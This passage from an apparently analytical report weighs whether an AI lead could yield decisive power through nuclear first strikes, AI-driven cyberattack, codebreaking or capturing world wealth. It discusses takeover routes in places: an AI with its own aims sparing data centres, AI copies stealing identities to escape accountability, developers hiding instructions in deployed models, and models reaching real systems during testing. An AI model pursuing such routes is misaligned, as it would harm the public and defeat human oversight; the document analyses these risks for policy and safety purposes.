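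The attacker would face difficulties that an ordinary company's network does not pose. States protect these systems heavily and run several in parallel, with different software and sometimes with no digital technology. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not connected to a network. An intruder would probably need access for a long time, which would risk discovery and might look like the start of a nuclear attack. For the same reasons, it could not test its methods on the real system and would have to practise on a model built from whatever it knew about some of the most secret networks in the world.

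Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership appeared to be gone. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more states might adopt such systems if they feared that AI could disable their arsenals.

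Giving up human control of nuclear weapons would make deterrence harder to defeat but accidental nuclear war more likely. Scharre and Depp report that in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control nuclear weapons. But a state losing its ability to retaliate might decide that keeping humans in control was too risky.

Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of nuclear command, although nuclear uses of AI currently have lower priority than others. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that safeguards have not kept up, and calls for new safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. AI that helps protect a network could also introduce new weaknesses, so it is hard to know whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

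### Shooting down the survivors

Current missile defences would let an attacker tolerate only a few mistakes. A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect them, predict their paths and hit targets moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Pimpale counts only 44 American interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If these chances are independent, a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead requires six interceptors, so the entire stock would be enough for about seven warheads. China had more than 600 warheads in 2024.

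Firing missiles has always cost less than intercepting them. Pimpale illustrates this with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. If AI cut the leader's cost to $100,000 per interceptor while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, missile defence would start to make economic sense. At six interceptors per warhead, the leader would spend $600,000 to counter a $1 million missile.

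This advantage depends on recognising decoys. If the rival put four convincing decoys alongside each warhead, the leader would need 30 interceptors per warhead, costing $3 million. Even if its interceptors were accurate enough to need only two per object, it would need ten, which would cost as much as the missile. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but rivals would hide the data it needed and could stage misleading missile tests.

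A rival could also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle bombs into enemy territory in advance. Goldstein and Salib describe a more desperate option, in which a weak state threatens to trigger a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. Interceptors could not stop that, but a threat to ruin the world's climate would be hard to make believable.

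### Why a first strike has to be nearly perfect

Suppose a rival has 100 nuclear weapons and a first strike destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*<sup>100</sup>. If *p* is 0.99, which would be a remarkable military achievement, this chance is only about 37 per cent. If *p* is 0.95, it is 0.6 per cent.

Missile defence helps the attacker because it can intercept weapons that survive the attack. The table shows what would happen if a defence stopped 90 per cent of those weapons, far more than any existing system could.

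| Chance of destroying each weapon | Survivors stopped by missile defence | Chance that no weapon gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | None | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | None | 90% | 0.1 |
| 95% | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 0.1 |

These figures explain why Pimpale says that missile defence makes the whole plan viable. They also understate the difficulty, since a single missile submarine may carry up to 200 warheads.

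The assumption of independence also matters, because if one method finds every launcher, the strikes will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, a plan with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each weapon would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 100 and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The attacker would have a much better chance of complete success, but a single error, such as mistaking decoys for launchers, could leave it facing the whole arsenal.

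*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must value victory before a first strike is worth attempting:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the probability that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of the attempt itself. If we ignore *I*, a strike with a 37 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. With a 0.6 per cent chance, victory must be worth nearly 170 times the damage. The paper argues that the risk of retaliation does not restrain a race to AGI in this way, because it assumes that the winner would dominate so completely that nobody could strike back. Winter-Levy and Lalwani dispute that assumption.

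The formula counts every failure as equally bad, but losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Acton and Panda describe a long-running disagreement over how much this matters. Current US strategy assumes that victory in a nuclear war is possible, so planners aim to limit the damage by destroying as many enemy weapons as they can. Critics reply that the United States could not limit the damage meaningfully, because Russia and China can always take steps to keep enough weapons safe. Acton and Panda leave the question open because nobody has the evidence to settle it.

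An attacker willing to lose several cities needs a lower probability of success than the table suggests. A dictator might accept such losses more readily than an elected president. An AI with its own aims might not care about the cities, but it would presumably want to protect the data centres and power stations it needed to run.

Whoever ordered the strike would also have to believe the estimate. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not test this claim without starting the war. As with the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s, having the capability would not guarantee the will to use it.

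### Could a large AI lead make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale accepts that a successful first strike is nearly impossible today, but he thinks the main obstacle is cost rather than physics. An attacker would have to prevent its rival from launching while the attack was on its way, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept whatever survived. It would also have to overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold. A country far enough ahead could then afford the satellites, drones and interceptors it needed, while its rivals still paid the old prices.

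He suggests that more accurate missiles would also weaken the taboo. Much smaller warheads could then destroy silos, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in about ten minutes, leaving its leaders too little time to assess the warning and respond.

The tenfold saving is possible but would be hard to achieve. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both costs, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the original total. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent.

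Some of that reduction could come from suppliers. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. They can cost over $100,000 even though their physical parts may cost only a few thousand. But the suppliers would have to automate their work too, and pass on the savings through lower prices.

Timing is a bigger problem. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become capable of a disarming strike, and that the United States is currently only about seven months ahead of China. If that gap stayed the same, China would match the AI that the United States started with about seven months into the American project, when less than a third of it was complete. The leader would need a much longer lead, or one that grew quickly. Pimpale expects leads to lengthen because governments will guard AI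 secrets more closely and better AI will speed up further AI research.

Rivals can also expand their arsenals considerably in two to five years. China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads in 2019 and a little over 600 in 2024, and American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Acton and Panda predict that Golden Dome, the missile defence system the United States is now pursuing, will prompt China and Russia to build more weapons well before it provides much protection against either country's arsenal. Pimpale answers that an AI leader could neutralise each new silo for less than it cost to build, but this depends on his tenfold saving being right.

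While the project was under way, a losing state could also sabotage the leader's AI systems or cut off its chip supplies. In the extreme, it could attack data centres, at the risk of starting a war. It could propose a treaty, but the leader would have little reason to sign one that gave up its advantage.

### How much time would rivals have?

Winter-Levy accepts that very fast progress in AI could change his conclusion. If AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt, there may be a window in which a first strike could succeed. He and Lalwani think governments should prepare for this possibility even if they consider it unlikely.

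Some adaptations take many years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival might discover how to track these submarines before all of them were in service. Others are much quicker. A worried state could send more submarines to sea, move its launchers out of garrison, build decoys or prepare to launch on warning.

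The threatened state would have to know that it was in danger, however. It would see a rival launch thousands of satellites, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how the rival analyzes data it already collects. Such an improvement would also come closest to a pure software advantage, so it deserves more concern than the larger and more visible projects on Pimpale's list. But the attacker would still have to rehearse its plan, adapt its forces and persuade its leaders to act, and Winter-Levy expects all of this to take much longer than a technical breakthrough.

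The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that deterrence will last. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, though it could help more people obtain weapons of mass destruction.

Tom Davidson argued that the country leading in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage just by outgrowing the rest of the world. Winter-Levy objected that nuclear deterrence would still constrain that country. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a massive economic lead would also bring a massive technological lead, which would probably let the country remove its rivals' second-strike capability at some point. He acknowledged that this was speculative, because he was thinking about the limits of technology, including tiny machines that could double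 in number every month. Another participant added that a country with most of its industry in space would have much less to fear from a nuclear attack on Earth.

Davidson is probably right about a large enough gap, since there is no reason to think today's submarines could hide from technology a century ahead of them. His argument also avoids a problem with Pimpale's. A country that only grew richer would not threaten anyone's survival on any particular day, so its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop it. By the time they saw their deterrent failing, they might have few good options left.

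But Davidson's route starts with a country that already produces most of the world's output, so it is of little help to an actor whose only advantage is military. That actor would have to defeat deterrence while its rivals still had economies large enough to respond. Pimpale thinks a state could do this if its AI lead lasted for years. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this is very unlikely unless progress is so fast or so well hidden that rivals have no time to respond.

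A developer acting alone would be in a weaker position than any of these states. Pimpale thinks that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt a disarming strike, because they have large defence budgets and nuclear arsenals as well as leading AI industries. A developer might build a model that finds every submarine and launcher, but it would need a government to supply the missiles to destroy them. That government would have to trust the model's results enough to risk retaliation against its own cities.

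## Could superiority in cyberattack be enough?

Cyberattack is the narrow capability AI developers are closest to having. A developer can attack computer networks with little more than its own models and chips, whereas defeating a nuclear state would take missiles, satellites and years of production. Outside testers have also measured how good the models are at cyberattack.

### A network with no planted way in

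In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", a simulated computer network that an AI system has to break into by itself. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that AISI had planted for the models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route and stronger security, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

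AISI gave three OpenAI models a goal and left them to work out how to reach it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

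The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

No model had completed The Last Ones, an easier AISI range with weak defences and a planted route, until April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also reports that this version beat a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

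The conditions on Zero Energy favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, so the results don't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had turned off one Windows protection, that the software lacked recent security updates, and that the network was small and had no real users. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they could probably do more than the test required.

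AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using these models for hacking. The results therefore reflect what OpenAI could do, since a developer can switch off its own safeguards, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that they do not reflect public use.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that attackers could use the model to endanger real systems, but that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, the skill an attacker who wanted lasting power would need most, it scored 52 per cent, up only one point from the older model.

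### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company rates dangerous capabilities and what safeguards each rating requires. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model rates "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

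OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, and it paused some internal work with the model. On 1 September it gave Astra the Critical rating, partly because the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. AISI thinks its own results support the rating. Irregular's conclusion is more cautious, perhaps partly because testers use "hardened" for targets of very different difficulty.

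OpenAI's Critical rating is a judgement about severe harm. A Critical model might give someone what Sotala called a major strategic advantage, but neither of OpenAI's conditions requires that the attacker could then govern anyone.

### What a developer could gain

Money would not limit a campaign of this kind. Breaking into 100,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17 million at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, which OpenAI earns in about three hours. Many real networks would be harder to break into, especially those with people guarding them, but others would be easier. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems while their developers were testing them, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

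A developer could steal money, but it would have to steal an enormous amount to change its share of the world economy. Stealing secrets might be more useful. A lagging developer could take a competitor's model and training methods, while the leading developer could learn how close its competitors were and how governments planned to respond.

Sabotage would help the leader most directly. If the leader planted a hidden fault that slowed a competitor's research by a fifth for a year, the competitor would lose about ten weeks of progress, a large addition to a lead that may be only a few weeks long. But the leader would have to do the same to every serious competitor without any of them noticing. It could not sabotage open-weight models that people had already downloaded, though it could interfere with work on their successors.

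A developer could also disrupt power, transport or payments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to use AI against critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*). Although such disruption is the most frightening use of cyberattack, it may help a developer that wants to rule less than any other use would.

### From disruption to control

Intruders tend to lose access to a network once its owners discover them. The owners can fix the flaw, change passwords or disconnect machines, and usually warn others. This makes a large campaign fragile. Suppose a developer uses one secret flaw to enter 1,000 networks, and each network's defenders have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it in any week. The chance that nobody finds it in the first week is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and the chance that nobody finds it in the first month is about 2 per cent. The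 developer could protect itself by using a different flaw in each network, which AI makes much more practical than it used to be. But defenders who noticed a few intrusions would start looking for the rest.

Some systems are also hard to reach, because states keep the most important ones, including much of nuclear command, off ordinary networks. Isolated systems can still be attacked. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection. But it took years to prepare and got in on equipment that people carried. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

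Damage does not make people obey, either. In December 2015, hackers linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually. In 2017, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine spread abroad and did damage that the American government estimated at about $10 billion. Ukraine did not submit after either attack, and Russia sent an army in 2022. An AI might do far more damage, but American officers who studied the likely effects of an atomic attack on the Soviet Union in 1949 expected it to unite Soviet citizens behind their government.

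Criminals use cyberattacks to make companies pay ransoms, so these attacks can force some compliance. But a ransom is a single payment that costs the victim less than holding out. A government asked to hand over power would face a permanent loss, so it would have much more reason than a company to endure the damage while it looked for a way to fight back.

The attacker would also have trouble making its threat believable. Proving that it could shut down a country's power grid would show engineers where to look for the vulnerability, but without proof the government might not believe the threat. A nuclear missile, by contrast, remains just as dangerous after a rival learns that it exists.

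Finally, victims can retaliate by means other than hacking. A government that identified the attacker could arrest its executives, cut off power to its data centres, or bomb the data centres if they were abroad. Wrecking other countries' economies would also destroy the customers and suppliers that the developer depends on.

A patient developer might avoid most of these problems by never disrupting anything. It could read officials' messages, blackmail some officials, slow its competitors and learn of planned regulation before it became public. This resembles the corporation Kokotajlo imagined, which gains control of its government without fighting it. The developer would still need officials who did what it wanted, and it would have to keep the operation secret, perhaps for years, from governments whose own agencies use the same kind of models.

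The difference between disruption and control would also shrink if machines replaced the people a ruler needs. Soldiers, police officers and technicians can refuse a hacker's orders, but armed drones and factory robots might follow whoever controls their software. Developers would be better placed than outside hackers to gain that control, because armies, banks and laboratories already run their models. A developer that hid its own instructions in those models would not need to break in. This is a reason for concern about a more automated future, but it does not give any developer that kind of power in 2026, because people still do most of the work of coercion and can shut down most machines.

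### How long has a cyber lead lasted?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as the most capable hacking model yet. By the end of the month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete The Last Ones, a cyber range, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today dates AISI's report on GPT-5.5 to 30 April, so Anthropic's public lead on this measure lasted about three weeks. OpenAI then moved ahead when GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the same range than Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

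OpenAI may have a longer lead now. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on the Zero Energy range, so its results there do not show whether any of them would succeed. A developer also has each new model to itself before release. OpenAI recognised in early August that Astra might be Critical and was still preparing to release it on 1 September, so it had almost four weeks of exclusive use. However, OpenAI announced this period publicly and spent part of it restricting its own work with the model.

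Open-weight models take longer to catch up. AISI puts their lag in cyber capability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. If that lag holds, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra will be available for anyone to download in the first half of 2027. But AISI warns that its findings do not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps that began in April.

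A short lead matters more when progress is fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the faster rate, a developer with a three-week lead would have a model that could complete tasks about a tenth longer than its competitor's model could, and a seven-month lead would make them nearly three times as long. The three-week lead would hardly matter in a conflict. The seven-month lead might, but recent leads of that length have been over open-weight models, and other frontier developers have stayed much closer.

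### The same models in defence

A lead in hacking capability can also help defenders. While only a few companies have a powerful hacking model, they can give software makers access to it to fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, recommends using AI to strengthen systems in advance, detect intruders and automate the response.

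These efforts have already led to more software flaws being fixed. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes how Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

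On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly used cheap open models or resold access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. So far, the damage has come from widely available AI and from organisations that neglect basic security. The NCSC's David Chismon argues that AI currently favours attackers because they can use it more freely than defenders can. A hacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital could lose its records.

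Widespread repair of software flaws is a serious problem for a developer planning to use a secret advantage. Each time another company's model finds a flaw, the developer may lose one it was keeping secret. It keeps only those that nobody else's model can find, and a competitor's next model may find those too. The developer could refuse to help defenders, but it would lose sales and might attract suspicion. It could also pretend to help while leaving hidden flaws in the software it repaired.

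Mathematical proof can protect against both tricks and undiscovered flaws. For example, researchers proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. That work took about 20 person-years, so such proofs have been rare, but AI could greatly reduce the effort. A cleverer attacker cannot get around a correct proof, and a customer who distrusts the developer can check it independently.

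But each proof covers only the property proved. It doesn't protect against a stolen password, a badly configured network or a faulty chip, and most software in use has no proof at all. Proofs could eventually make the best hacking models much less valuable, but for now, old and badly maintained systems will leave attackers plenty of ways in.

### Could codebreaking be enough?

Codebreaking might seem a better route to domination than hacking into networks one at a time. Anyone who could secretly break widely used encryption could read private messages, forge the digital signatures on software updates and impersonate banks.

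One way to do this would be to find a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Such an algorithm could break codes because one can write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem.

An algorithm can be a great advance in theory and still be useless for codebreaking. Suppose an algorithm could solve any 3-SAT problem with *n* variables in 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps, where *k* is *n*/log<sub>2</sub>*n* and so grows more slowly than *n*. A problem with 10,000 variables, a plausible size for a modern cipher written as a 3-SAT problem, would still take about 2<sup>750</sup> steps. Trying every key of a standard 128-bit cipher takes only 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is already far beyond any computer.

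Common public-key encryption does not depend on 3-SAT taking exponential time. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor in less than exponential time, and engineers chose longer keys to allow for this. The larger question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, remains open.

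A developer that learned to break common encryption would have a more lasting advantage than an ordinary intruder, because replacing a cipher across the world takes years and the developer could still read any messages it had already recorded. But it would have to use this advantage sparingly to keep it secret. Britain and its allies read many German messages during the Second World War, and Germany never realised how many. This helped the Allies enormously, but they still needed armies and fleets to win.

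### A narrow skill from general models

The models that beat Zero Energy are general-purpose systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the same model also leads in software engineering, science and professional work. AISI had already warned that cyber skills were emerging from general progress in AI, according to gentic.news. This is unsurprising, because attackers, like good programmers, have to understand unfamiliar software, test ideas and keep working after failures.

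A developer is unlikely to get far ahead in cyberattack while staying level with its competitors in everything else, because competitors that build an equally good general model will probably get most of the hacking skill with it, even if they never set out to. A developer with a very large cyber lead would more likely have a large general lead too. It would then also have better AI researchers, engineers and advisers, and would not have to rely on hacking.

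A developer can make a general advantage narrow by selling a model that does office work but refuses to attack networks. It then shares most of the model's abilities but keeps cyberattack for itself and the users it approves. This gives OpenAI an advantage in cyberattack over its ordinary customers that it doesn't have in programming or research. OpenAI doesn't gain this advantage over Anthropic or Google, because they can also use their own models without safeguards.

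## Could a developer capture wealth faster than the world creates it?

In a 2014 comment on Grace's post, diegocaleiro argued that a project could eventually dominate the world without producing much itself, if it stole wealth at "a faster absolute pace" than the economy was growing.

To capture wealth faster than the world creates it, a developer would have to take more in absolute terms, not just grow at a higher rate. A thief's takings could double every year, growing much faster than the world economy, and still be only a tiny part of the wealth the world adds.

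Christiano answered that this plan works only for someone who is better at theft than the rest of the world. A thief's income depends on how well other people defend themselves and how many other thieves are after the same money. If AI makes one company better at stealing, similar AI will soon help banks detect fraud and other criminals compete. Christiano also thought that a firm rich enough to dominate the economy was much more likely to have its own assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

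### How much a thief would have to take

World output is about $120 trillion a year and grows by about 3 per cent, or $3.6 trillion, annually. Wealth, meaning what people own minus what they owe, grows by much more because the prices of shares and houses also rise. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that households added a record $40 trillion in 2025, bringing their total wealth to $570 trillion (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026). UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth at 10.8 per cent, compared with McKinsey's 7.3 per cent, but notes that a weak dollar made wealth outside the United States look larger.

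Recorded theft is tiny by comparison. IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre, puts losses in 2025 at $20.877 billion. World output grew by about 170 times that amount, and household wealth by about 1,900 times. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* points out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime, and the FBI hears mainly from Americans. Even if true worldwide losses were 100 times as large, all cybercriminals together would have taken a little over half of the growth in output and about 5 per cent of the growth in wealth.

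The FBI received more than a million complaints, so the average loss was about $20,000. At that rate, a thief would need about 180 million successful frauds a year to take $3.6 trillion. Targeting the rich would make this easier. UBS estimates that 58 million people have more than $1 million each and together own about $250 trillion. Taking $62,000 a year from each of them would bring in $3.6 trillion, or 1.4 per cent of their wealth.

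Fraud, which relies on deceiving people, accounted for 85 per cent of the recorded losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment scams alone cost victims $8.6 billion, while IC3 lists only $435 million under data breaches. A developer that wanted to steal on a large scale might therefore gain more from an AI good at persuasion than from one good at breaking into networks.

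### Why stolen wealth is hard to keep

Much of the world's wealth is houses, land and other things that a thief cannot move. UBS estimates that financial assets make up 79 per cent of gross personal wealth in the United States, 52 per cent in mainland China and 26 per cent in India. Even financial assets are mostly entries in records kept by banks, companies and courts, which can reverse a fraudulent change once they notice it.

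In 2016, for example, hackers sent orders to transfer $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York. Banks stopped or recovered most of the money, but the hackers got away with about $81 million. A theft of trillions would be impossible to overlook, and governments would probably cancel the transfers, even if that damaged confidence in the banks.

Stolen cryptocurrency is easier to keep, because no bank can reverse the payment. North Korea steals it on a large scale, using trained hackers whom foreign police cannot arrest. The research company Chainalysis estimates that North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $2 billion over the whole year. Based on revenue figures for July 2026, Anthropic takes in that much every eleven days. A developer with a popular product would be risking a lawful income much larger than what it would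 gain from theft.

Diegocaleiro replied to Christiano that an AI could make theft more effective by stealing identities instead of money. It could then "become" a company wherever only a name, a signature or an account represents that company. It could also create copies of itself that counted as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it responsible for what they did. He also suggested combining theft with honest production and with attacks on people who might organise a response. He cited the Italian mafia, which runs lawful businesses, acts as the police in some places and destroys important points of coordination within the real police.

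The mixed strategy is more plausible than theft alone. Lawful income would hide stolen income, and a divided or corrupted police force would be slow to recover anything. But the mafia has used such a strategy for more than a century and has grown rich in parts of Italy without governing the country. In 1987, a court in Palermo convicted more than 300 of its members in a single trial. An AI's copies would also have to run on computers that somebody owns and pays for, which would give investigators a place to start.

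### Taking a share of growth lawfully

A developer could also capture wealth by charging for what its systems do. A short formula, devised for this report as an illustration and not taken from the debate, gives the amount it would need to capture.

Suppose that world output starts at 1 and the developer's share is *s*. Output then multiplies by *G*, so the world adds *G* − 1. If the developer captures a fraction *c* of everything added, its output becomes *s* + *c*(*G* − 1). Dividing by the new total, *G*, gives its new share:

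share = *c* − (*c* − *s*)/*G*

As the economy grows, the last term shrinks and the developer's share approaches *c*. The developer can therefore reach half of world output only if *c* is more than half. A developer that captured 40 per cent of all growth for centuries would approach 40 per cent of world output but never pass it.

If a developer starts with almost nothing, world output has to grow by a factor of *c*/(*c* − 0.5). The table shows how long this takes at the world's present growth rate of 3 per cent and at 30 per cent.

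| Fraction of growth captured | Growth in output needed | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | Never enough | – | – |
| 55% | 11-fold | 81 | 9 |
| 60% | 6-fold | 61 | 7 |
| 75% | 3-fold | 37 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.25-fold | 27 | 3 |
| 100% | 2-fold | 23 | 3 |

At today's growth rate, even a developer that captured every dollar of economic growth would need 23 years to become dominant. It could become dominant quickly this way only if the world economy grew far faster than it ever has.

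Lawful capture would provoke less resistance than theft on the scale that diegocaleiro described. A thief who takes more than the world adds makes everyone else poorer every year. But if world output rises from 1 to 6 and a developer captures 60 per cent of the growth, the developer's output rises from almost nothing to 3, and everyone else's rises from 1 to 3. The rest of the world would become three times as rich while it lost its majority of output, and many people might see no reason to object until late in the process.

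A smaller target, such as the 2.5 per cent of output that the world spends on armed forces, would be much easier to reach. If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year, a developer that captured a tenth of that growth would have an income of this size in about ten years.

### Could one company capture more than half?

Workers receive slightly more than half of the world's income, by the International Labour Organization's estimate. If AI did all the additional work in the world, and one developer collected everything that would otherwise have gone into wages, *c* would be only a little above half. The developer would have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that. To capture much more, it would need to own a large share of the land, machines and other capital that earn the rest of the world's income.

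A developer might try to get around this through financial trading, since a trader can profit from industries without working in them. One commenter on Grace's post cited a fund whose AI program had gained 41 per cent in 2009, compared with 19 per cent for the Dow Jones index of American shares. Another replied that the Dow was a poor comparison because it covers only about 30 companies, and that there were fewer funds of this type, managing less money, than seven years earlier.

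The best real example of rapid wealth capture is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American company that trades by computer. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees for three decades. At that rate, $1 billion would grow to more than $1,000 trillion in 30 years. Yet the fund's total profits were a little over $100 billion, because Renaissance kept the fund to about $10 billion and paid out the gains. Large trades move prices against the trader, so a method that works with $10 billion may not work with $100 billion. A better AI could find more opportunities and so trade more money, but its trades would also move prices against it once they were large enough.

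A company can capture a large share of a small country's growth. The Finnish research institute ETLA estimated that the phone maker Nokia contributed about a quarter of Finland's growth between 1998 and 2007. But even at its peak, Nokia accounted for only about 4 per cent of Finnish output, and it lost most of its phone business after Apple and others introduced smartphones. An AI developer would have to capture more than twice Nokia's share of growth, across the whole world and for much longer.

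### How much do innovators keep?

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all the rest through lower prices and better products. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially kept about 7 per cent, and that their extra profits then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors caught up.

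This figure is not an estimate of *c*, because surplus differs from output. Surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what it costs to provide, while output counts what people pay. Suppose a program saves an accountant work worth $5,000, sells for $200 and costs $100 to run. The surplus is $4,900, and the developer keeps $100, about 2 per cent of it. But the sale adds $200 to recorded spending, half of which is the developer's profit. If the accountant uses the free time for other paid work, output rises further and the developer's share of the increase falls.

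A developer could therefore keep a small share of the surplus and still capture a larger share of the growth in output. But it is hard to see how 2 per cent of the surplus could equal 60 per cent of the growth in output unless most of the benefits of AI were not counted in output.

An essential industry does not necessarily make up a large share of the economy either. Everyone depends on farming, but it makes up only about 4 per cent of world output, because farmers became so productive that food got cheap. If AI made office work almost free, that work might also shrink as a share of the economy, and people would spend more of their money on whatever remained scarce.

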